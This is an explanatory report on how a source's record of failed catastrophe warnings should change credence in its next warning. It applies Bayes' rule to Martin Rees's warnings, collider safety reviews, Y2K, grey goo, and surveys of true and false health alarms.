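# Should a source's record of warning about many catastrophes change credence in each warning?

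## The question and the probability ideas behind it

Some people and institutions warn about many different catastrophes, most of which never happen. In this report, a source is whoever issues a warning, and its record is its past warnings together with what happened afterwards. A listener's credence in a claim is the probability the listener gives to it. The question is whether a source's record is evidence that should lower a listener's credence in its next warning, and by how much.

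The British cosmologist Martin Rees is a good test case. In 2003 he published a book on the dangers of the new century, called *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who criticizes this kind of writing, counted "some dozen" dangers in it. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, lists several: biological weapons, laboratory accidents with modified germs, unchecked nanotechnology, AI, and collider experiments that might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could engulf the Earth. Colliders have run since then without destroying the Earth. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), Rees still warns of catastrophe, naming as nightmares an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the global networks for electricity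 and the internet. The question is whether his earlier warning about strangelets should lower a reader's credence in his warning about a pandemic.

Rees's record is hard to score, because even a warning with a number and a date can go unresolved for years. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, Rees bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning before 2021, would cause a million casualties within six months. Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity. Covid-19 did far more damage than the bet required, but the terms excluded natural pandemics. When the bet fell due in January 2021, the two men agreed that nobody could yet rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so they postponed the settlement. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article giving both men's position, Rees (2021) conceded that the bet might never be settled. A friend of both,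 writing in The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, expected Rees to end up paying and thought that would be the wrong result.

### Three situations behind "crying wolf"

People who accuse someone of crying wolf may be describing any of three situations, and the evidence works differently in each.

In his book, Rees warns of many different dangers. Colliders, germs and power grids have very little in common, so the safety of colliders is almost no evidence about germs. It may be evidence about how Rees chooses what to worry about and how strong a case he needs before he speaks. It should therefore lower credence in his pandemic warning only if it gives us reason to trust his warnings less.

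In Aesop's fable, one source repeatedly warns of the same danger. Each night without a wolf is therefore evidence about the danger as well as about the boy's reliability, because a valley where no wolf appears for a hundred nights probably has few wolves. This inference holds only if the danger stays about the same size. Rees thinks the danger from biotechnology is growing, and people who warn about AI say the same about AI when critics accuse them of crying wolf. If they are right, early years without a catastrophe are a poor guide to later ones.

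When many sources warn of one danger, a listener has to decide whether one source's failed warnings should count against another. Pinker traces predictions of the end of the world from the Hebrew prophets through televangelists to men with sandwich boards. Their failures count against a virologist only to the extent that the virologist reasons as they did. Agreement among sources raises a similar problem, since agreement among ten people who have all read the same alarming report is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who worked the matter out separately.

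One person can be an example of all of these cases. Rees warned of a dozen dangers in 2003, has warned of engineered or escaped pathogens for more than twenty years, and is one of many scientists who warn of them. The objection that he has been wrong before means something different in each case.

### What a warning commits its source to

A warning can be categorical ("This will happen by 2030") or probabilistic ("This has a 1% chance of happening by 2030"). If 2030 passes without the event, a source who gave the categorical warning was wrong. A source who gave the probabilistic warning was 99% confident of that outcome, so it is only very weak evidence against them. Suppose a rival had put the chance of the event at zero. The rival gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 1 and the source gave it 0.99, so a listener's odds should shift towards the rival by about 1%.

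Listeners often hear the second kind of warning as the first. When an interviewer for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* asked Rees whether he was predicting the end of the world, Rees said no. His claim was a 50% chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. The book has a slightly different version, which Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted in order to doubt it: the odds are "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will survive the century. (The two versions could come apart. A terrible war from which civilisation recovered would fulfil the first and arguably not the second.)

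The absence of the catastrophe since 2003 is only weak evidence against that estimate. Suppose the 50% risk came from an equal risk in each of the 97 years from 2003 to 2100. The chance of getting through the first 23 years without the catastrophe would then be about 85%. Someone who thought the risk negligible would have put that chance near 100%. The evidence therefore favours the negligible-risk view by a ratio of only about 100 to 85.

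That 50% covers the whole list, too, so it does not make each item a prediction. Rees also does not take the items equally seriously. He was "not too concerned" about asteroids, according to an account of a Sunday Times interview republished by CSER, the Cambridge research centre he co-founded. A critic would have to show that Rees predicted a dozen catastrophes before counting each one as a failed prediction.

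One fair objection is that a source who only ever states small probabilities is very hard to prove wrong. Pinker points out that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a figure of .01 or .0001 for an unlikely event in a complex system is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Putting a number on a warning makes it possible to score in principle, but doesn't make the number well founded.

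### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing a credence in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99: one chance for, ninety-nine against. As Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, puts it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

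The prior odds are the listener's odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a danger is real, and the evidence is that a source has warned of it.

If the prior is 1% and the likelihood ratio is 10, a warning raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Whole numbers make it easier to see why. Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible dangers are real, and the source warns of 90% of the real ones and 9% of the unreal ones. It then gives 90 correct warnings and 891 false ones, so about 9% of its 981 warnings are correct.

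This is a rather good source. It is ten times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an unreal one, and its warning multiplies a listener's credence by nine. Yet about ten in every eleven of its warnings are false alarms. When real dangers are rare, even a useful source will produce a long list of false alarms, so the list alone cannot show that the source is useless. Judging that also requires knowing how often the source stays quiet about things that turn out harmless, which almost nobody records.

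A source's record can change the prior, if the listener treats the past warnings as a sample of how often such dangers turn out to be real. It can also change the likelihood ratio, if the listener treats them as a sign of how well the source tells real dangers from unreal ones. Suppose the record justifies a fivefold cut in either the prior or the likelihood ratio.

| What the record changes | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Credence after the warning |
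|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| The prior | 0.2% | 10 | 2% |
| The likelihood ratio | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 2 | 0.4% |
| The likelihood ratio, down to no information | 1% | 1 | 1% |

Cutting the prior and cutting the source's likelihood ratio both bring the credence down to about 2%, but they give different results when someone else issues the warning. Suppose it comes instead from a second source with a clean record and a likelihood ratio of 10. A listener who had cut only the first source's likelihood ratio ends at 9%, while one who had cut the prior still ends at 2%, having concluded that this kind of danger is rarely real, whoever warns of it.

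A run of false alarms might mean that such dangers are rare, or that the source has poor judgement. Lowering both the estimated frequency of the dangers and trust in the source is legitimate only if the record supports both changes. The more of the run one explanation accounts for, the less is left for the other to explain, so attributing every failure in full to both explanations counts the failures twice.

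The last row of the table describes the villagers' situation in the fable. If the boy shouts just as often when there is no wolf as when there is one, his shout has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the villagers' credence in a wolf unchanged. A bad record can remove all the support a warning would have given, but the warning lowers credence below the prior only if the source is more likely to warn when the danger is unreal than when it is real. Such sources may exist, but a source that is merely excitable isn't one of them.

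### Believing less and doing less

A lower credence does not settle what to do. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 million and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs $1 million. The expected loss is $9 million at a credence of 9% and $2 million at 2%, so the precaution is worth buying either way. If it cost $5 million, it would be worth buying at 9% but not at 2%, and the lower credence would change the decision. The villagers' real mistake may have been not sending one man up the hill to look, which they could have done even if they hardly believed the boy.

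The sum can also come out against acting, because precautions do harm too. A small credence in a catastrophe is a poor reason to start a war, for example. Pinker (2018) writes in *Enlightenment now* that false alarms "can themselves be catastrophic". An essay adapted from the book gives two examples: fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, which set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its leaders justified by the possibility of an Iraqi nuclear bomb.

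### The case for a discount, and the case against

Pinker's chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* is a widely read statement of the sceptical view. He does not use Bayesian terms, but most of his points fit them easily. Some concern the prior. When arguing for his side of the bet, he observed that doomsday predictions are easy to make and have all proved false, and that if "an extreme and specific category of event" has never happened, the odds are against it. Others concern the likelihood ratio. He argues that people overrate dangers that come vividly to mind, and that forecasters of disaster look serious and responsible while measured commentators look complacent. If that is right, commentators gain by warning whether or not the danger is real, and a warning they would have given anyway is little evidence of danger. His remaining arguments are about action. He says that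 people can worry about only so much, that exotic scenarios distract them from climate change and nuclear war, and that a public that thinks it is doomed will stop trying.

He does not discount every warning by the same amount. He grants that the scare over the Y2K computer bug does not make all warnings of catastrophe false alarms, and he calls climate change and nuclear war real and far from solved. When he dismisses the idea that AI will destroy humanity, he compares it to Y2K, but then he attacks its premises with arguments that do not depend on earlier failed prophecies.

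The opposing view is that each warning must be judged on its own evidence. *Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay defending people who warn about AI, accepts the argument from failed prophecies as a valid induction from past cases but objects that the induction is weak. Trends break, and a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, so every such prediction up to now was bound to have failed. The essay treats the record as a rule of thumb for people who know nothing else, and argues that anyone who can examine the evidence for a particular danger ought to do so. Rees gives a related reply to Pinker's long charts of human progress. In finance, a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, and he thinks the risk from pandemics is likewise concentrated in rare, extreme events, which a run of good years may not include.

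The arithmetic gives this side considerable support. In the table, a bad record made a difference of a factor of five. A sound calculation showing that some mechanism cannot work, or a laboratory result showing that it can, might make a difference of a factor of a thousand, and the character of whoever raised the alarm would then hardly matter. The sceptic's list of failed warnings also proves less than it seems to, since anyone can make a matching list of warnings that people were harmed by ignoring.

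But many people can't follow the advice to "look at the evidence". Most of those who hear a warning about engineered viruses cannot assess the virology, and nobody can assess the evidence in a dozen fields. So they have to rely on the source, and its record may be among the few things they can check.

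## Three warnings that did not come true: colliders, Y2K and grey goo

Lists of failed predictions of doom often include three: that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, that the world's computers would collapse on 1 January 2000, and that microscopic machines would multiply until they had consumed all living things. None of this happened, but the reasons are very different, and anyone who counts all three as plain failures will misjudge some of the people who gave the warnings.

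### Colliders

A collider accelerates two beams of particles and crashes them into each other. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides the nuclei of gold atoms. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the alarm to the letters page of Scientific American, where a reader named Walter Wagner worried that RHIC might make a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won the Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible, but that a strangelet was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He also wrote that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but the press took up the question anyway.

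Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow. If nothing stopped it, the Earth would become a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that a catastrophe would require four things to be true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to produce one, and that lump would have to be negatively charged. They thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two.

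They also used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they have been causing similar collisions since long before there were people. Iron nuclei have struck other iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon some 10²⁸ times, with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven machine. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. Martin Rees, whose long list of dangers opened this report, helped to invent this kind of argument. In 1983 he and the astrophysicist Piet Hut used it against the fear that a collider might tip empty space into a different state and destroy the universe.

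The argument had a gap, because a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would fly on at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could settle. RHIC's beams meet head on, so a strangelet made there might come out almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which could also make slow strangelets. These would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star that contained one would eventually blow up like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and from this Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk was at most about two in a billion for each year of running. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

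#### Kent's criticism of the bounds

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, thought this sentence was wrong, and he was right, because a risk of two in a billion a year, kept up for 500 million years, gives a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also calculated how many expected deaths the bound allowed. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound came to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that allows an expected 120 deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told New Scientist that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". British rules for nuclear waste aim for a risk below one in a million a year of killing a handful of people. Kent argued that the same standard, scaled up to everyone on Earth, would require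 a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

The Brookhaven review contained a worse error. Its first version gave several bounds on the risk, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were, and described one of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that the error came from a calculation that seems more reassuring than it is. If RHIC were almost certain to produce a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving unharmed. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC, but not a 1-in-10,000 chance of one.

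Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the phrase after Kent complained, tightened their weakest bound to about 1 in 100,000, and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They now rested their case on theory, which Kent did not dispute. A bound is only an upper limit on the risk, and he accepted that the true figure might well be zero. He objected to physicists offering the public an upper limit as if it were comforting in itself.

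#### Black holes at the LHC

The 1999 review had dismissed black holes in a few lines, on the grounds that gravity between colliding particles was so weak that a machine able to make one was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001 two groups of theorists calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN near Geneva, might make a black hole every second. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reassurance.

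CERN's 2003 safety study therefore relied instead on Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes give off radiation and shrink, which meant that ones this small should vanish at once. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, a leading expert on it, co-wrote a paper that called its existence "an open question". Critics of the LHC quoted him, although he told the New York Times that they had missed his point, since physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

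So CERN needed an argument that would work even if Hawking was wrong. Giddings and Mangano (2008) provided one in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They first argued on very general grounds that tiny black holes should decay. If they did not, most would start with an electric charge and probably keep it. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, yet both have survived. If the black holes were instead stable and neutral, in many versions of the extra-dimension theory they would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before they could destroy the Earth. In the remaining versions they would grow faster, but cosmic rays would then also have produced black holes that became trapped in dense white dwarfs and neutron stars, destroying stars that astronomers can see are billions of years old.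 Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Physicists appointed by CERN then wrote the official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). They calculated that cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth alone, and they found "no conceivable danger". Johnson, a law professor, noticed that the confidence grew as the papers moved up the hierarchy. Giddings and Mangano had called the risk insignificant, the review group called it inconceivable, and CERN's policy committee said the work excluded "any possibility" of danger.

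The collider's critics made different claims. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at Tübingen, calculated that the world might end a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, claimed only that "a residual catastrophic risk" remained after Giddings and Mangano's analysis, and suggested raising the energy in small steps. Giddings and Mangano replied to one of his two arguments within three weeks but had not replied to the other when Johnson wrote. Wagner sued, and in 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so the court never ruled on the physics.

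RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and the LHC began its high-energy collisions in 2010. The Earth survived both, which counts against Rössler, because the LHC has run close to its full energy since 2015 and his five years have passed. It is little evidence against Plaga, who would have expected survival too. It also supports CERN less than John Ellis, one of the review's authors, suggested in August 2008, when he told colleagues that within a few weeks "we will know that LSAG was right" (LSAG was his review group). The slow scenarios that Giddings and Mangano examined would take at least 300,000 years to destroy the planet, so a few weeks without incident couldn't rule them out. The good evidence against the fear was available before the LHC started, so a critic who ignored the white dwarfs in 2008 made a mistake regardless of what happened afterwards.

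### Allowing for a flaw in the safety argument

The defenders were almost certainly right that the machines were safe, but a new theory overturned one of their arguments within two years, they quietly stopped relying on another, and they misdescribed several of their numbers. This raises the question of how confident a listener should be in a conclusion that stays the same while the arguments for it change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that a physicist has made a mistake somewhere is vastly larger.

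Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The public wants to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe, and the two differ:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, say another one in a thousand. Then:

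P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of 10⁻⁹, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's figure smaller would barely change the total, which would still be about one in a million with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰.

One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite research on medical journals suggesting that between 1 and 10 papers in every thousand would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also counted about 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing one. In the collider debate itself, RHIC had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark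 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that part of the safety case ignored an observation selection effect, since nobody lives on planets that were destroyed. They repaired the argument, and the risk still came out below 10⁻¹² a year.

The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what value to give it, and they offer their numbers only as illustrations. Jaffe and colleagues had already pointed out that finding a hole in a safety bound does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to exist. It removes one reason for confidence and leaves any others in place. A strangelet disaster still requires all four conditions. If someone gave each of them one chance in a hundred and treated them as independent, P(X|not A) would be 10⁻⁸, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would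 add only 10⁻¹¹ to the risk. The formula shows convincingly that 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a believable probability for the whole question, but it can't show that the right one is 10⁻⁶.

Some critics objected that the argument would apply even to dropping a pencil, since nobody can be perfectly certain that is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion figure rises to about one in ten million. They recommend relying on several independent arguments, so they praised the layered arguments in Giddings and Mangano's paper, though they thought the LHC needed more study. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*,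 an earlier paper by Kent, proposes that one group should make the case for safety while another tries to refute it.

The formula also applies to confident warnings. If a source says that doom is 99.9% certain on the basis of a single argument, a listener who thinks the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and that doom has a 1% chance otherwise, should put the chance of doom at about 80%. The source's record can help the listener estimate P(A), the chance that the argument is sound. If the source's arguments have often contained mistakes, P(A) should be lower for the next one, whether it supports a warning or a reassurance.

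### Y2K

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtraction would take 65 from 00 and give a 35-year-old's age as minus 65. Nobody seriously disputed that the fault existed, but people disagreed about how many systems had it and how much would break.

Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with a Computerworld article headed "Doomsday 2000". Despite the headline, his warning was conditional. Such a warning says that harm will follow if people do, or fail to do, something, and events test it only when that condition is met. De Jager said that systems would fail unless their owners repaired them. The owners of the most important systems did, and by early 1999 he was saying that the worst had been avoided.

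In 1998 Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance that Y2K would cause a global recession at 70%. This was a forecast of what would actually happen, so he had to allow for the repairs he expected people to make. The world economy grew strongly in 2000. Yardeni had given only a 30% chance of no such recession, so if a rival had given 95%, our credence in the rival relative to Yardeni should rise by a factor of about three. The repairs don't excuse his forecast unless they went much better than anyone could have foreseen in 1998.

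Common estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs run from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Governments also set up an international centre to share information, and American and Russian officers worked together in Colorado over the new year so that a computer fault would not be mistaken for a missile attack. A few things still went wrong. The Pentagon lost images from some of its spy satellites for several hours. Monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants, without any danger to the public. The most serious known case came to light months later in Sheffield, where a hospital computer had got mothers' ages wrong and given more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

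Many of the programmers who made the Y2K repairs are sure they prevented a disaster, and resent the idea that the problem was a hoax. The US Senate's special committee called its final report, in February 2000, *Crisis Averted*. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, disagreed in a 2005 paper on the causes and costs of the scare. He pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and came through about as well. So did large numbers of small businesses that had done little, and schools, many of which were nowhere near ready in late 1999. Many organisations had also begun their financial year 2000 during 1999, and programs that looked ahead had been handling dates after 2000 for some time, without the wave of failures that the alarming forecasts implied. Quiggin concluded that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and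 fix whatever broke. He thought officials had poor incentives, because they would be blamed for a failure but not for spending too much.

This is the right kind of evidence, because the claim that precautions averted a disaster is very hard to test inside a country that took them. But the comparison with unprepared countries is rougher than it looks. The American council that co-ordinated the repairs replied that less prepared countries relied less on computers and that late starters could borrow fixes others had already paid for. A small firm running a standard accounting package might do nothing and still receive a corrected version from the manufacturer, but a large bank with millions of lines of its own ageing code had no such help. We can therefore learn little from unprepared schools about what would have happened to such a bank if it had done nothing.

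Both sides are probably right about different systems. Engineers found and fixed real faults in bank, payroll and billing systems, and some of those faults would have caused expensive trouble. The experience of Italy and the small firms is strong evidence against the popular prediction that planes would fall from the sky and whole economies would stop. It also suggests that much of the money bought very little. After Y2K, a listener should therefore think better of the programmers who said particular systems needed repair, and worse of the people who forecast the collapse of civilisation.

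### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, from one to more than 68 billion. In less than two days, if they did not run out of raw material, they would outweigh the Earth. A version that could live on ordinary plants and animals might reduce the biosphere to a mass of copies of itself, which became known as "grey goo". Drexler put no probability on this but offered it as a reason to be very careful about building such machines.

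The fear reached a much larger public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Joy worried about anything dangerous that could copy itself, including engineered germs and robots, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years.

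Other scientists doubted that grey goo would ever happen. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that no mechanical arm could pick up and place single atoms the way assemblers required. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology in 2004 and found no evidence that anyone could make self-copying machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. They thought regulators should worry instead about whether the tiny particles already going into consumer products were poisonous.

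In the same year, Drexler himself revised the warning. He and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal Nanotechnology that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming assemblers. A small factory with fixed machinery and piped-in raw materials would work better and, like a car plant, could not spread on its own. Grey goo would therefore be very unlikely to start by accident. Somebody would have to design it on purpose, which would be difficult, and they thought that people who wanted to do harm would find easier weapons, which still worried them.

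Drexler's original warning was about what would happen if assemblers escaped, and nobody has built an assembler. Someone who thinks escaped assemblers would eat the biosphere and someone who thinks they would soon fail both expect no grey goo in a world without assemblers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the absence of grey goo should not change a listener's credence in the conditional claim. Phoenix and Drexler did give a good engineering reason to lower that credence.

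Forecasts of when the machines would arrive, however, can be checked once the date passes, whether or not anything dangerous happens. Joy's 20 years ended in 2020, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, now better known for warning about AI, had as a young man expected the technology by 2010. Anyone who predicts a disaster from a future invention is multiplying two probabilities. If a source gives a 50% chance that the invention will exist by some date and a 20% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is 10%. If the date passes with no invention, that counts against the 50% estimate but is no evidence about the 20%, so critics are wrong to count it as a failed prediction of catastrophe.

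### Four kinds of non-event

These cases suggest at least four reasons why a disaster may not follow a warning, and each affects the source's record differently.

| Kind of non-event | What happened | Effect on the source's record |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The conditions for the harm were in place, and it did not follow | Counts against the source, more heavily the more confident the warning was |
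| Prevented | People acted on the warning and removed the danger | Counts in the source's favour, given separate evidence that the danger was real |
| Untested | The condition in the warning never arose | No effect |
| Never probable | The harm was very unlikely from the start | Counts against a source who called it likely, and hardly at all against one who called it a remote possibility |

The strangelet fear belongs in the last row. A single warning can also belong in more than one row. Joy's essay contains a forecast about assemblers that has proved wrong and a fear about their escape that has not been tested. The Y2K alarm covered both faults, which programmers prevented, and a recession, which did not happen. Scoring a source fairly often requires splitting its warnings into separate claims, which most lists of failed prophecies don't do.

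Sources have a motive to classify their failed warnings as "prevented", but the absence of a disaster doesn't show that anyone prevented it. The claim deserves credit only when there is something to check it against, such as a country that didn't prepare or a test in which the unrepaired program crashed. Critics, in turn, are tempted to call every non-event "never probable". But a year without a disaster is almost as likely if the risk was one in a hundred as if it was one in a billion, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence, like the white dwarfs in the collider case.

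Such good evidence is rare and tends to exist for the dangers that are easiest to study. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel suggests that people who worry about human extinction end up most worried about the risks that are hardest to analyse, because careful study usually eases worry and some risks are hard to study carefully. If so, colliders are a poor guide to the warnings that remain, because physicists could show that colliders were safe with a calculation and observations of old stars, and nobody can rule out an engineered pandemic that way.

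## How often past warnings were right, and which past warnings to count

People remember the collider, Y2K and grey goo alarms because no disaster followed, so these cases can't show how often warnings fail. Finding that out requires counting the failures in a set of past warnings that includes ones that proved right. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class, and how often something happened in it a base rate.

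Two surveys of health and environmental alarms appear to count how often past warnings were right. One found that 13 of 31 alarms were false. The other examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second survey covered only alarms that had already been called false.

### Mazur's 31 health alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University judged 31 alarms about technology with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He found 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had collected public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971. Mazur's cases include fluoridated water, the insecticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill.

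Opinion on many of these cases has changed since 1977, so Lawless could not have chosen them for how they turned out. That makes his list much better evidence than one compiled from memory by someone with a point to make. But with only 31 cases, the true share of valid alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, even if the cases were a random draw from all such alarms. They were not random, because Lawless wanted public controversies, which leaves out alarms that experts dismissed within a week and dangers that a manufacturer quietly fixed.

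Mazur's 58% is also easy to misuse in Bayes' rule. It is the share of alarms that proved right, so it already takes into account that someone raised an alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 possible dangers, it corresponds to the 9% of warnings that were correct, not to the 1% prior. A listener who used it as a prior and then raised it because of the warning would count the warning twice.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped a reader judge an alarm at the time. Alarms that came out of normal research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than alarms from government officials or campaign groups. Alarms that appeared on their own were also true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of health scares. Alarms that journalists or campaigners had hyped were about as likely to be true as any others, so heavy publicity had a likelihood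 ratio of about 1.

He found these patterns in the same 31 cases that they describe, so they may work less well on new ones. They also fail on one of the most famous warnings, Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which warned about DDT. Carson had some scientific training but was a writer and did not work at a research institution. Her readers also remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true warning about the drug thalidomide. Both patterns suggested that her warning was probably false, but DDT was harming birds.

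### Why 4 in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a suspected danger without waiting for full proof. Critics say it leads to a lot of needless regulation. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and listed 88 cases in which someone had alleged needless regulation. They then checked each case against scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

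They accepted four cases as false alarms. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a blight to ruin much of the harvest, but the blight did far less damage than the year before. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but, most scientists now agree, not in people. American regulators were slow to permit food irradiation despite good evidence that irradiated food was safe to eat. And in 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died.

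The Fort Dix strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the vaccine programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, after about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time. A false alarm may have been a reasonable warning when it was given, and if so it should do little harm to the source's reputation.

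The figure of 4 in 88 measures how often accusations of false alarm held up. It doesn't show that under 5% of warnings were false alarms, because the relevant false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings, and the 88 cases are accusations. A search of the critics' writings could have produced much the same list whether governments had acted on a hundred warnings or ten thousand. The two surveys also overlap, because Mazur's book is one of four works that supplied most of the 88 cases.

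Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had responded with regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and most of the original study's authors later withdrew their support for its findings. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case is not among Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms. The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason.

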